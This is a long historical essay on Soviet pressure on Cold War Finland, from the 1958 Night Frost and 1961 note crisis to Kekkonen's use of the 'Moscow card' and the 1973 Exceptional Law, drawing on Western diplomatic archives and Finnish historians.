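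Soviet leaders disliked Fagerholm's government and criticised it constantly, but Paasikivi kept it in office. It governed from 1948 to 1950, since Singleton places its formation after the 1948 election and Kekkonen was prime minister from 1950, according to Country Studies. Holmila and Ahonen's dates of 1949–1951 are therefore slightly off.

Finland refused while Stalin was alive, Soviet troops were stationed at Porkkala, and the country still owed reparations. Even so, the SKDL stayed out of government until 1966.

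### The Night Frost, 1958

Ten years later Fagerholm was prime minister again, and this time the Soviet Union forced him out. In the July 1958 election the SKDL went from 43 seats to 50 and became the largest group in parliament. Fagerholm left it out of the broad coalition of Social Democrats, Conservatives and Agrarians he formed at the end of August. Moscow resented the exclusion of the Communists. It also saw Fagerholm as a front man for Väinö Tanner, the Social Democratic chairman, who had gone to prison after the war as one of the politicians held responsible for it.

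The Soviet government recalled its ambassador, put off naming a new one and suspended trade talks. Nikita Khrushchev said that a "night frost" had fallen on relations, which gave the crisis its name. Nobody threatened an invasion. But about 30 per cent of Finland's foreign trade was with the Soviet bloc, according to the CIA's *Soviet Pressure on Finland*, and the economy was already weak. Nearly 30,000 people in a labour force of two million were out of work, and the agency thought the number might reach 100,000 by March. It attributed the unemployment to Finnish goods losing ground in Western markets. It also noted that the Finnish government, which was negotiating for Western loans, tended to exaggerate the Soviet pressure.

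On 26 November Washington authorised its ambassador, Hickerson, to secretly offer $6.52 million in aid under its farm-surplus programme. The Finnish authorities publicly rejected American offers and privately ignored them. On 4 December the Agrarian ministers walked out and the government resigned. Singleton says it fell on a domestic issue, but according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the resignation, the Agrarians' stated reason was that Fagerholm's government could no longer maintain good relations with the Soviet Union.

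Kekkonen then tried eleven times in six weeks to form a coalition. On 13 January 1959 he appointed an Agrarian minority government instead, as a second US State Department *Editorial Note* records. He met Khrushchev in Leningrad, where Khrushchev more or less admitted that he had intervened, and Kekkonen did not challenge him. Finland also gave up its interest in joining the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which had grown out of the Marshall Plan.

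In its *Despatch From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* (1959), the US embassy in Helsinki blamed Kekkonen for the Agrarians' withdrawal and described the basic causes of the crisis as internal. Finland's leaders had started to appease the Soviet Union in advance because they believed they would be at its mercy in a real emergency. The embassy thought that better leaders might have taken the "perhaps not too serious risks" of independence. It was easier for Americans to call the risks small, since Finns would have borne them, but the embassy was right to worry about the precedent. Ekedahl wrote in 1972 that the episode had given Moscow a de facto veto over who could govern, because Finns concluded that no government could survive Soviet disapproval and chose never to test the idea again.

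The conclusion rested on little evidence. Fagerholm's government fell after three months, when its own members left, so nobody found out what the Soviet Union would have done if it had stayed in office, or whether American aid could have replaced the lost trade.

### The note of 1961

On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Foreign Ministry handed Finland's ambassador in Moscow a note asking for military consultations under the 1948 treaty. A month earlier the Soviet head of state, Leonid Brezhnev, had visited Finland and praised the friendship and confidence between the two countries. The note cited West German military depots in Denmark and Norway, the transfer of a German naval headquarters to Flensburg on the Baltic, and plans for a joint German-Danish naval command. The Soviet government argued that these endangered Finland as well as the Soviet Union. Kekkonen was touring the United States at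 the time.

The Finns first tried to buy time. Their foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, met his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, and offered a guarantee that foreign policy would not change before the coming elections. Gromyko replied that Finland had two elections ahead, one perhaps as late as the next summer, and that this was a long time to wait. Kekkonen brought the parliamentary election forward to February. But on 16 November a Soviet deputy foreign minister told the Finnish ambassador that a delegation must come soon.

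Moscow added that military talks might be unnecessary if Finland gave "proper political guarantees". Hallama, a senior Finnish official, tried to find out from the Soviet side what these were. According to the telegram of 17 November in the State Department files, he learned only that Finland should propose some and that Moscow would then say whether they were enough. A state in this position must make offers without knowing what would be enough, so, like the uncertain state in the model above, it has a reason to offer more than it needs to.

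Kekkonen flew to Novosibirsk in Siberia and met Khrushchev on 24 November. He asked Khrushchev to postpone the consultations, arguing that they would create tension and, in the words of the communiqué in Reuters' *Kekkonen in Russia*, a "war psychosis" in Scandinavia. Khrushchev agreed, but Kekkonen made a concession in return. *Important dates*, Finland 100's chronology for the centenary of independence, records that he accepted that the Soviet view was correct, and that Khrushchev expressed confidence in Finland's ability to manage its own neutrality. Holmila and Ahonen therefore give the Finns too much credit when they write that Finland rejected the Soviet proposal.

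The American embassy tried to list what each side had gained. In its telegram of 29 November, also in the State Department files, Finland's gains come to some kind words and a delay that Moscow could end whenever it liked. The Soviet side had gained rather more:

- Kekkonen's commitment that Finnish policy and Finnish leaders must always be acceptable to Moscow;
- a presidential election that now amounted to his reappointment;
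- his public statements that Soviet fear of Germany was understandable, that Finns must not criticise Khrushchev, and that Finland would have itself to blame if it lost its independence.

The embassy expected Finns to become more nervous about disagreeing with the Soviet Union on anything, and newspapers to say less about it. Kekkonen spoke more gently on his return. *Finland Able To Continue Policy*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, summarises his speech. He said that either the Soviet Union trusted Finland's political leadership or it had to get its security through the treaty. He denied any secret conditions, but his statement meant that Finland could avoid consultations by having leaders Moscow trusted, and he was plainly the leader it trusted most.

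On 2 January 1962 Kekkonen was a little franker. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Kekkonen and the Ambassador to Finland (Gufler)* (Gufler, 1962) records that he was confident the request would not return soon, but admitted that military talks might be unavoidable if the Russians pressed hard next time. When the ambassador remarked that other countries had survived periods of bad relations with the Soviet Union, Kekkonen agreed that there was a point beyond which Finland could not go. He did not say where that point was, but he hoped the Russians would never push Finland that far.

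### How Moscow applied pressure

In the fullest early analysis of the note, *Strategy and Techniques of Influence in Soviet-Finnish Relations* (1964), the political scientist Kalevi Holsti argued that nearly everyone had misread it. British diplomats had suspected that Moscow wanted to pull Finland into the communist bloc, perhaps with new bases or a radar system. Some French observers thought Moscow wanted recognition for East Germany. Holsti made an exception for a *New York Times* analyst who thought the note was really aimed at Denmark and Norway, to discourage them from closer military work with West Germany.

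Holsti started from geography and military planning. Alexander I had taken Finland from Sweden in 1809 mainly to protect St Petersburg, and in Holsti's view long-range weapons had done little to change Finland's place in Soviet planning. Moscow had a fixed picture of what Finland should be, and Finnish leaders adapted their diplomacy to it. Holsti thought Moscow was again using established methods to preserve the status quo, and that the note posed no new threat to Finnish independence.

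His reading helps explain why the pressure took so little effort. In 1958 the Soviet Union only stopped doing routine things, such as keeping an ambassador in Helsinki and negotiating about trade. In 1961 it invoked a treaty clause and left the Finns to work out what would satisfy Moscow. Ekedahl adds that it also exerted influence day to day through frequent private meetings with Kekkonen, contacts with the parties, and articles in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, which Finns searched for hints as carefully as East Europeans did. A stronger country can keep up this kind of pressure for decades. It works best on a neighbour that already expects the worst, since a postponed trade meeting is not very frightening in itself.

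Calling the Soviet aim the status quo is problematic, though, because each Soviet success became part of the arrangement that Moscow defended the next time. After 1958 that arrangement included a say in who governed Finland, and after 1961 it also included a president whose re-election was nearly certain.

### Did Kekkonen arrange the note?

The note came at a good moment for Kekkonen, who faced a presidential election in early 1962. A coalition that included the Social Democrats had united behind Olavi Honka. Khrushchev hinted that he would have no worries about Finland's neutrality if Kekkonen stayed in office. Honka's coalition broke up, and Kekkonen won easily.

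The historian Hannu Rautkallio argued in a 1992 book, whose Finnish title describes Novosibirsk as stage-setting, that this was no coincidence. He claimed that Kekkonen had asked for the note so that he could rescue the country from it and show that only he could deal with the Russians, and that the Soviet leaders were glad to help because they wanted him in power too. Juhani Suomi, who wrote a long series of books on Kekkonen, has most consistently defended the opposite view, that the crisis was genuine. Holmila and Ahonen describe the dispute in a footnote and treat it as still open.

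The American telegram of 17 November partly supports Suomi's view that Kekkonen did not stage the crisis. It describes Kekkonen and his foreign minister as deeply shocked by the renewed Soviet demand, and Kekkonen as apparently worried that he had called elections too hastily. The Finns could not work out what guarantees Moscow wanted, which Kekkonen would presumably have known if he had planned the crisis. In its telegram of 29 November, the embassy added its own judgement that Kekkonen had stalled after 30 October, when he could have given in at once.

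But the embassy heard about the shock and the puzzlement from Hallama, who was defending his president. In the same conversation he called the rumours of collusion unfair and said it was time for Honka to withdraw. And if Kekkonen did have a private understanding with Moscow, his officials need not have known about it and would have rushed around looking for definitions in the same way. The telegram of 17 November also reports that Kekkonen had already decided on something like early elections before the note came. Rautkallio's supporters can read this as preparation, and Suomi's as ordinary politics that the crisis overtook.

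Both versions may assume too much planning. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev one reason to press on NATO's northern flank, and the Finnish election gave him another. He could see without Kekkonen's prompting that the note would damage Honka, and Kekkonen could use it without having ordered it. Singleton, who is friendly to Kekkonen, says Kekkonen readily used what he heard in Novosibirsk against Honka's supporters. This explanation fits the American evidence best and requires no secret agreement, but a Soviet record of what the two men's intermediaries said in the summer of 1961 could overturn it.

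Whether the one Soviet request for consultations was staged matters beyond Kekkonen's reputation. If it was, we can learn almost nothing from it about how much independence Moscow would have tolerated.

### Trading with the West, 1960–1973

Finland depended on Western markets, and each step towards them required some arrangement with Moscow. In November 1960 Kekkonen prepared to go there to discuss Finland's planned association with the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group that included Britain and Sweden. The Soviet Union was pressing hard, and he meant to discuss giving its goods most-favoured-nation treatment, which would let them enter Finland on terms as good as any other country's. In a telegram in the State Department files, the American ambassador asked Washington for permission to promise limited economic help, which he hoped would stiffen Kekkonen's backbone. EFTA accepted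 Finland as an associate in January 1961.

The next attempt, a Nordic economic community known as Nordek, failed. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had negotiated it, but Finland backed out at the last minute in the spring of 1970. Arter writes that Moscow ruled out Finnish participation in March despite Kekkonen's best efforts, and Ekedahl counted Nordek among the Soviet vetoes. Denmark and Norway were hoping to enter the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, so Nordek might have brought Finland in with them. On 6 April President Kekkonen explained to parliament why the government had not signed. The speech survives in French as *Allocution de Urho Kekkonen* (Kekkonen 1970).

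Three months later Finland bargained much harder. In February Brezhnev, who now led the Soviet Communist Party, had asked Kekkonen to extend the 1948 treaty, which still had five years to run. Finnish officials thought he seemed unusually anxious, probably because the Soviet Union was about to negotiate with West Germany. They remembered that Paasikivi had got Porkkala back when he renewed the treaty in 1955. So Kekkonen's economic advisers told him to get as much as he could in return, above all freedom to deal with the EEC.

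The US State Department's *Intelligence Information Cable* (1970), which the CIA prepared, describes the talks of 17 to 20 July 1970. Kekkonen left Moscow for a side trip to Kiev and gave his chief negotiator, Risto Hyvärinen, strict orders not to give way on trade. At 12:20 on the last day, it still seemed the Finns might refuse to sign the communiqué. Then the Soviet side gave in and accepted the Finnish emphasis on the word "neutrality" and, by an unwritten understanding, Finland's wish to make its own trade arrangements. Finland extended the treaty by twenty years and said it was willing to buy natural gas and a second nuclear power plant. Kekkonen privately called the trip his greatest victory in dealing with the Soviets.

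The victory did not last very well. The Soviet promise was unwritten, and Moscow was evidently able to demand concessions for it more than once. Finland signed its free-trade agreement with the EEC only in 1973, after making further concessions. It made a similar agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, which Holmila and Ahonen describe as economically useless. According to Arter, Moscow also made its acceptance conditional on Kekkonen staying in office, and parliament extended his term by a special law. Ekedahl, writing while the matter was still undecided, had already listed the treaty renewal, economic concessions and overtures to Comecon as Finnish efforts to win Soviet approval.

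Holmila and Ahonen ask what would have happened if Finland had signed with the EEC and refused the Comecon agreement, and they answer, "Probably not a lot". They may be right about Comecon, since both governments knew that the EEC agreement was the one that mattered. But Moscow had stopped Nordek only three years before, and a Finnish president could hardly have been certain that it would not object again.

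### The generals say no

Finland was firmest about its army. According to Arter, the Soviet Union regularly tried to arrange joint exercises with Finnish forces between 1954 and 1978. Holmila and Ahonen write that it sought both exercises and closer military association in 1974 and again in 1978, when the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, pressed the case himself that summer. The Finns refused each time, and the Soviet side did not pursue the matter.

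The commander of the Finnish forces, General Lauri Sutela, had a large part in this. He was oriented toward the West and did not fully trust President Kekkonen. He sometimes kept information from him because he feared that Kekkonen might yield to Soviet pressure.

His predecessor had asked for Soviet support for a plan to "democratise" the armed forces along the lines the far left wanted, and in exchange had promised a looser reading of the 1948 treaty than Finnish officers normally gave it. Kekkonen dismissed him, ostensibly for approaching the Soviets behind the president's back. Within a few years, one commander was more accommodating than Kekkonen and the next was less so, so Finland's firmest refusals depended quite heavily on who was commander.

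### Silence over three invasions

Finland's government did not condemn the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979. On 4 November 1956 the United Nations General Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions. On 14 January 1980 the Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan, by 104 votes to 18 with 18 abstentions. Finland abstained both times. The Assembly never voted on the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on it in the Security Council, where Finland had no seat that year.

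An abstention does not prove fear, since India also abstained in 1956 and 1980 and had no Soviet army on its border. Finnish diplomats could say that a neutral country stays out of quarrels between the great powers, but Finns often criticised American foreign policy, so they did not apply the rule evenly. Holmila and Ahonen conclude that Finnish neutrality leaned towards the Soviet view of the world. Time's *Pressures and profits of a special relationship with the Soviets* also found Finland's diplomats "conspicuously silent" at the United Nations.

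The Finns had a better practical argument for not protesting. A Finnish protest would not have saved anyone in Budapest or Prague, and the Western governments that did protest were not going to fight. Nobody can say how much a protest would have hurt Finland, because Finland never made one. Holmila and Ahonen think the real damage was at home, where Finns gradually stopped judging world events by any standard except prudence.

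### Did Moscow retreat whenever Finland refused?

| Episode | What Finland did | Soviet response | What Moscow got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagerholm's minority government, 1948–1950 | Refused to drop it | Criticism | Nothing |
| Fagerholm's coalition, 1958 | Let it fall | Ended the pressure, kept attacking Social Democrats | The removal of the government |
| Request for consultations, 1961 | Asked for a delay | Postponed the talks | Assurances on policy and leadership |
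| Nordek, 1970 | Withdrew | No further pressure needed | Finland's absence |
| Treaty renewal, July 1970 | Held out for its terms | Gave way on the last day | Twenty more years of the treaty |
| EEC agreement, 1973 | Signed | Accepted it | Comecon agreement; Kekkonen in office |
| Joint exercises, 1974 and 1978 | Refused | Dropped the request | Nothing |

The table shows no case in which the Soviet Union punished a refusal that Finland maintained, so that part of Holmila and Ahonen's claim holds. But "retreated" describes only the first and last rows well. In 1961, July 1970 and 1973, the Soviet leadership settled in exchange for concessions, which could be called either a Soviet retreat or a Finnish one. The Soviet Union gave way each time over the exercises, but later asked again.

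The more serious difficulty is selection. Finnish leaders chose when to refuse, and they may have done so only when they had good reason to think it was safe. If Moscow makes ten demands and is prepared to enforce five, Finns who can tell which five will refuse the others and succeed every time. If Moscow is bluffing on all ten and the Finns refuse five at random, they also succeed every time. In both cases a historian sees Moscow back down after all five refusals, but in the second case Finland made five unnecessary concessions.

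The details help a little because they show that Finns did not always know which refusals were safe. In July 1970 they were still uncertain a few hours before the signing. In 1978 Sutela worried that the president would yield where he himself would not, so two well-informed men may have judged the danger differently. Paasikivi held firm in 1948 when even Truman expected an intervention. If Finns sometimes refused without knowing whether it was safe, and Moscow had been ready to enforce most of its demands, at least one refusal should have gone badly.

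However, four refusals are too few to rule out a one-in-three risk of losing the country's independence, which no responsible president would accept. Even if each refusal, in 1948, 1970, 1974 and 1978, had carried a one-in-three chance of serious trouble, Finland would still have got through all four unharmed about one time in five, since (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.2.

Finland tended to refuse what the Soviet Union wanted most and to yield on lesser matters. If Holsti is right that Soviet interest in Finland was mainly military, then joint exercises should have mattered more to Moscow than the party membership of Finnish ministers, and Finland refused the exercises. But exercises might have alarmed Sweden and Norway and upset the balance that Moscow wanted to keep, so the Soviet general staff may have wanted them much more than the Politburo did.

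The claim that Finns tested the limits too rarely looks strongest for 1958. Paasikivi had protected an earlier government under Fagerholm against a harsher Soviet leader, and nothing happened. Kekkonen gave up on Fagerholm's 1958 government after three months of cold diplomacy and stalled trade, even though American aid was on offer. The 1958 coalition did differ from the earlier government in that it included Conservatives, Tanner had returned to lead his party, and the Communists had just won an election, whereas they had lost the one before the earlier government took office. But in 1958 Finland mostly risked a bad winter for its exporters, and because a country can recover from that, the limit was worth testing. Kekkonen also disliked Fagerholm's government, as Holmila and Ahonen point out, so he had little reason to find out whether it could survive.

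The claim is much weaker for Nordek. Kekkonen apparently wanted the agreement and tried to get it past Moscow, so he was not simply guessing at a Soviet objection. Ekedahl also judged that a punitive invasion had become steadily less likely since the 1940s, and that Moscow did not want to spoil its peace campaign in Western Europe. If so, the intervention threshold was rising through the 1960s while Finns still took a high level of Soviet influence for granted. That would produce more excess restraint over time even if nobody in Helsinki became more timid.

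### What the Western archives add, and what Moscow's might

Western files contain more about what Finland was offered than about what it could have relied on. American help in 1958 was economic and did not include a promise to defend Finland. The embassy advised keeping it secret. In a December telegram in the State Department files, Hickerson asked Washington not to bring Finland before the NATO Council, because further offers might scare the Finns off. He believed the assurances had at least given them an alternative to giving in.

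In 1961 the US government was less patient. After the note arrived, the British embassy brought the State Department a paper on contingency planning, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. On 20 November the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, advised Kennedy to send Kekkonen a message before he left for Novosibirsk. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk warned against leaving Finland and the Soviet Union to settle the matter between themselves, since the Soviets would probably get much of what they wanted. Five days later, in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1961), he still wanted NATO to discuss the matter, with Norway and Denmark taking the lead, because the Soviets had only suspended their demand for consultations.

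The Finns repeatedly asked others to stay quiet. Rusk (1961) reported in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* that their foreign minister thought Western expressions of support might make things harder. Kekkonen told Gufler afterwards that silence had been the right policy. He thought a Swedish threat to abandon neutrality would have hurt Finland, although many Finns believed that the Soviet Union was held back by fear that Sweden would do so. According to another telegram in the State Department files, Finland's government said at the start of the crisis that it could hope for sympathy but not for material help. This was realistic about the military position but partly self-fulfilling for economic pressure, since Finland had refused the help it was offered in 1958.

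*The Western Powers and Finland during the Cold War*, by the historian Vesa Vares, traces how the Western view of Kekkonen improved between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. British and American officials never took him for a Soviet agent, but they thought he had wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would win the Cold War. By the late 1960s they had come to see him as the one Finn with enough authority to stand up to Moscow, and they worried about what would follow him. Their files are good evidence of what diplomats believed and what Finns chose to tell them, but poor evidence of Soviet intentions. The CIA's remark about exaggerated pressure is a reason for caution about Finnish informants who wanted Western money.

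NATO's files may add to the record now that Finland is a member. *Finlandization: Myths and reality* (2023), by a former reporter for Finland's public broadcaster, lists some of the questions they might answer: whether NATO expected Finland to fight, whether it thought the Finns might give up Lapland, and whether it had nuclear targets on Finnish soil. The answers would show what a war might have brought, but not how Moscow would have responded to a Finnish refusal in peacetime.

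Only Soviet records could do that, and the files from the Brezhnev years, which cover Nordek, the EEC agreement and the refusals of 1974 and 1978, are closed. A Politburo minute from March 1970 might show what the Soviet Union planned to do if Finland signed the Nordek treaty anyway, or it might equally show that there was no plan.

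## The domestic political record: how Finnish leaders used Moscow's expected reaction

Finnish voters had no access to the Politburo's minutes, which historians still cannot read. Somebody had to judge what the Soviet Union would tolerate, and a politician whose judgement other Finns trusted could use it against his rivals. Using Soviet approval or disapproval, real or alleged, as a weapon in Finnish domestic politics was called playing the Moscow card.

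### How Kekkonen became the man who knew

Finland's constitution made appeals to Moscow's expected reaction unusually powerful. The president directed foreign relations, nominated governments and senior civil servants, and could dissolve parliament. So the person Finns relied on to read Soviet intentions also had a large part in choosing ministers. A government still needed the confidence of parliament, so a president who wanted to keep a party out needed the support of other party leaders. A Soviet objection was a convenient argument because nobody had to criticise the party's programme or its voters.

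Kekkonen was already campaigning on his dealings with Moscow before he became president. *Campaigning between East and West* (Lounasmeri and Kortti, 2018) examines the films that promoted him. *For the Nation*, made for the 1956 election, shows him flying home from Moscow with President Paasikivi after the Soviet Union had agreed to return Porkkala. It ends with an appeal to continue the "Paasikivi-Kekkonen line" as a guarantee of Finland's independence. Until then Finns had called it the Paasikivi line, and Kekkonen's campaign team added his name for this election. Rival candidates complained that he was stirring up fear and taking personal credit for foreign policy. He won by 151 electoral votes to 149, and the campaign slogan became the official name of Finnish foreign policy.

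From then on, anyone who opposed Kekkonen seemed to oppose the policy that bore his name. His supporters could call them "untrustworthy in foreign policy", and sometimes extreme right-wingers or fascists. Holmila and Ahonen see this as a sharp break with Paasikivi, who wanted Finns to understand why the country held back and to avoid open hostility to the Soviet Union, but accepted that some disagreed. Kekkonen wanted Finns' support, and their careers came to depend on whether they gave it.

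The crises of 1958 and 1961 further strengthened Kekkonen's position. In *The Finnish Front Line*, Sander sees them as the template for Kekkonen's own "special" relationship with Moscow. In 1973, on the 25th anniversary of the 1948 treaty, Kekkonen said that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by signing a similar treaty in 1938. Finns who believed that an earlier refusal had led to war had more reason to fear refusing Moscow again.

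By 1968 even the Social Democrats, who had fought Kekkonen for years, supported his re-election, as did the Communists' alliance, the SKDL. Two men ran against him: Matti Virkkunen of the National Coalition, the main conservative party, and Veikko Vennamo of the populist Finnish Rural Party. Together they won 99 electors, about a third of the total, according to figures from a general history cited in Tero Karjalainen's master's thesis, *Maan etu vai puhdasta fasismia* (2004). A large minority of Finns would evidently vote against Kekkonen if they had the chance.

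### Home Russians

Kekkonen's claim to understand Soviet thinking was based on real access. *Suomen valtiojohdon ja Venäjän ulkomaantiedustelun vuorovaikutuksen uudet puitteet Neuvostoliiton hajoamisen jälkeen* (Ritvanen 2024) describes how intelligence officers had quietly carried messages between the two governments since the autumn of 1944. Paasikivi found them useful but did not want to touch the "ugly fish" himself, so he worked through left-wing Social Democrats and Kekkonen. Kekkonen, who had served in Finland's security police in the 1920s, was willing to deal with them himself. From 1956, as president, he dealt directly with the Helsinki chief of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service.

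Other Finns had their own Soviet contacts, and called such a contact a *kotiryssä*, or "home Russian". KGB officers and other Soviet officials sought lasting personal relationships with politicians, civil servants, journalists, business leaders and youth politicians who might become important. The Soviet side learned what was going on inside a party and could pass on its views without a formal note, while the Finn got early information and a reputation for being well connected. *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* instead applies the word to the Finns who kept up these contacts, but the Social Democrat Erkki Tuomioja used it for a Russian officer in a diary entry that Ritvanen quotes.

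These Finns told Kekkonen what they had heard from the two leading men at the Soviet embassy, Ambassador Vladimir Stepanov and Viktor Vladimirov, a KGB officer with diplomatic cover. The contacts gave many in the elite access to Soviet opinion, but most knew only what the embassy had told them. Kekkonen had the best overall view because he could compare what it was telling many different people.

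Leaders in other Western countries also used secret channels to Moscow. Virta notes in *Secret back channels in Cold War* that Robert Kennedy met a Soviet intelligence officer more than fifty times in 1961 and 1962 to relay messages for his brother, and that Willy Brandt had a similar channel. Finland differed from the United States in that its party leaders each had their own Soviet contact, whom they could consult about who should join the cabinet.

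### "General reasons"

In the 1970s, Finns described three non-socialist parties, the National Coalition, the Rural Party and the small Christian League, as "offside". Politicians said these parties could not join a government for "general reasons", and everyone understood this to mean that someone powerful objected to them. The phrase was hard to dispute because it contained no specific charge, and a party leader who heard it could not tell whether the objection came from the Soviet embassy or from Kekkonen.

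Laqueur believed that only parties with Soviet approval could take part in Finnish governments. Holmila and Ahonen reply that Kekkonen's opinion was the one that counted. Kekkonen had motives of his own. Lounasmeri and Kortti report that the National Coalition may have stayed out of office under him partly because Virkkunen's 1968 slogan, "The Country Needs a President", had irritated him.

The best test is the 1979 election, when the National Coalition won its highest share of the vote up to then but remained in opposition. Before the vote, *Pravda* had published an article strongly opposing the party. Arter reports that Stepanov probably wrote it, but that Vladimirov would apparently have accepted the party in government, or at least ministers known to be close to it. So there may have been no single Soviet position to obey. When a great power's representatives disagree, the person who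 interprets them for others can choose which one to believe and still truthfully report an objection.

Events after Kekkonen left office cast more doubt on the exclusions. The Rural Party joined a coalition in 1983, and Harri Holkeri of the National Coalition became prime minister in 1987. The Soviet Union did not punish Finland for either. Mikhail Gorbachev was in power by 1987, so Holkeri's appointment is weak evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev would have accepted eight years earlier. The Rural Party's entry is stronger evidence, because Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, then led the Soviet Union. By 1983, at least, keeping that party out was more restraint than Moscow required.

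### A leak and a law, 1972–1973

In August 1972 Kekkonen and Soviet leaders discussed Finland's planned EEC agreement at Zavidovo, a hunting estate near Moscow. Memoranda of the private talks leaked that autumn, and the minister for foreign trade, Jussi Linnamo, resigned over his alleged involvement in the leak. A year later a Helsinki court fined Antero Jyränki, the former head of the president's office, for disclosing the papers, according to The Press' *Disclosure fine* (1973). It had already fined Seppo Lindblom, a senior civil servant and former minister.

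Most governments would prosecute someone who leaked a head of state's confidential talks, so the fines alone prove little. But other Finns would have needed memoranda like these to check a president's account of Soviet wishes. While the memoranda stayed secret, the parties had to rely on what he told them.

The parties were meanwhile trying to keep Kekkonen in office. His term ran until 1974, and after supporters proposed another one, he announced that he would not run in the election. The Social Democrats asked the prime minister, Kalevi Sorsa, to lead talks among the parties. They wanted parliament to choose the president but could not find enough votes. The parties settled on an Exceptional Law that extended Kekkonen's term by four years, and he consented.

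The law set the constitution's rules aside, so it needed more than an ordinary majority. Parliament had to declare the bill urgent by at least five-sixths of the votes cast, or the bill would have had to wait until after the next parliamentary election. Parliament then had to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Parliament and its committees spent more than fifty hours on the bill. Karjalainen counted 185 speeches, including 130 by opponents and 54 by supporters.

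The parties explained themselves in the final debate on 17 January 1973, which Eduskunta's *Tasavallan Presidentin toimikauden jatkaminen* (1973), the parliamentary record, preserves word for word. Their reasons did not match:

| Speaker and party | Reason for supporting the law |
|---|---|
| Paasio, Social Democrats | Europe was changing, and Finland would benefit from keeping the same leader in foreign policy |
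| Aitio, SKDL | Kekkonen would protect friendship with the Soviet Union; the party would go on fighting the EEC agreement |
| Uusitalo, Centre Party | Kekkonen's achievements in foreign policy, and the support of most Finns |
| Holkeri, National Coalition | Finland's trading position was at risk, and the country should not split over foreign policy |
| Tallgren, Swedish People's Party | Political realities, including the EEC agreement and trade with the Soviet bloc |

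Aitio remarked that some on the right backed Kekkonen because they expected him to secure the EEC agreement, while Aitio's own party hoped to stop it. Both sides voted for him because each thought his standing in Moscow would serve its purposes. Tallgren came closest to naming the Soviet Union as the reason for tying the policy to one person. He said the grounds were too well known to need repeating and were a fact whether or not one liked them. Because supporters declined to state the argument, it would have been hard to rebut.

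Vennamo tried to make the law's supporters state the threat openly. He said Finland's international position had never been stronger, and asked when the people could vote if not now. By Vennamo's account, Prime Minister Sorsa had accused the law's opponents of fighting against Finnish-Soviet friendship. Vennamo answered that this amounted to saying Soviet leaders wanted to take the vote away from Finns, and that this insulted the Soviet Union. The reply was clever because it made Sorsa responsible for the threat he had hinted at. The Communist leader Aarne Saarinen called out that Sorsa was right.

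Shortly after midnight parliament declared the bill urgent by 170 votes to 28, with one blank. This required five-sixths of the 199 votes, or 166, so the law would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. The National Coalition was split. It had proposed a consultative referendum the previous April, which the government rejected, but a majority of its members voted for the law. If they hoped this would make the party acceptable, it did not work, because the party was still in opposition after its success in 1979.

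Supporters could fairly cite precedent. The historian Martti Häikiö has shown that Finland had chosen presidents by exceptional methods so often that such methods were closer to the norm. But the earlier cases had mostly come out of war and its aftermath, whereas in 1973 the country was at peace and the supposed emergency was Kekkonen's possible departure from office.

### Why the interpreter exaggerates

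A president can keep a party out of government by claiming even a small risk of a serious Soviet reaction. Suppose, for illustration, that letting the party in would bring the country 1 unit of benefit and that a serious Soviet reaction would do 20 units of harm. The country should keep the party out only if the chance of that reaction is above 5 per cent. If the real chance is 1 per cent, the expected harm is 0.2 units, and the party should come in. A president who wants it out for his own reasons need only convince others that the chance is above 5 per cent, which he can do by citing a *Pravda* article and appearing gravely concerned.

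Nobody will catch an interpreter who exaggerates the risk of a Soviet reaction. The party stays out of government and the Soviet Union does nothing, as would also happen if the risk had really been 30 per cent. An interpreter faces public disaster if he wrongly calls a step safe, but looks prudent for the rest of his career if he wrongly calls it dangerous. Even an honest interpreter therefore has reason to lean towards caution, so excessive restraint can build up without bad faith, and an interpreter who also profits from caution will lean further.

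Finland had plenty of other people with Soviet contacts who could have corrected the exaggeration, but they had little reason to try. A politician who said Moscow would not mind was asking the country to take a risk on his word, and he could be accused of being untrustworthy in foreign policy. It was safer to compete with Kekkonen for Soviet goodwill. The historian Timo Vihavainen, whose work Karjalainen summarises, found that Kekkonen's would-be successors tried to outdo one another in loyalty to him.

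Soviet officials could also have corrected Finns who overestimated the danger, but extra Finnish restraint did the Soviet Union no harm. The officers who dealt with Finns also had an interest in seeming important. In 1994, after the Soviet collapse, a Russian intelligence officer visited Jaakko Kalela, the Finnish president's chief of staff. Kalela concluded that the officer's service no longer had the KGB's old role as an intermediary between the two countries' leaders, though the officer and his colleagues tried to give the impression that it did. Soviet officers were presumably tempted to make similar claims during the Cold War, when they had better grounds for them.

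The incentive to exaggerate Moscow's likely reaction depends on the issue. When Kekkonen wanted something that Moscow might dislike, such as the Nordek agreement or trade with the EEC, he gained nothing by overstating the danger, and he tried to persuade the Soviet leaders to accept it. When the choice was between governments with and without his opponents, exaggeration helped him. If so, excess restraint should have been worse in domestic politics than in trade policy. This broadly matches Holmila and Ahonen's overall picture of fairly successful diplomacy abroad and damage to democracy at home.

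### Who left the record

Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from people who took part in them. Karjalainen found that almost all the politicians who had worked for the Exceptional Law later described it as an avoidable mistake. These admissions carry some weight because people rarely invent evidence against themselves, but they were also easy to make after 1991. Sorsa, who bore the most responsibility, still defended the law in his memoirs as being in Finland's interest. Tuure Junnila, a National Coalition member who opposed the law, called it a coup under the guise of legality in the title of his 1974 book.

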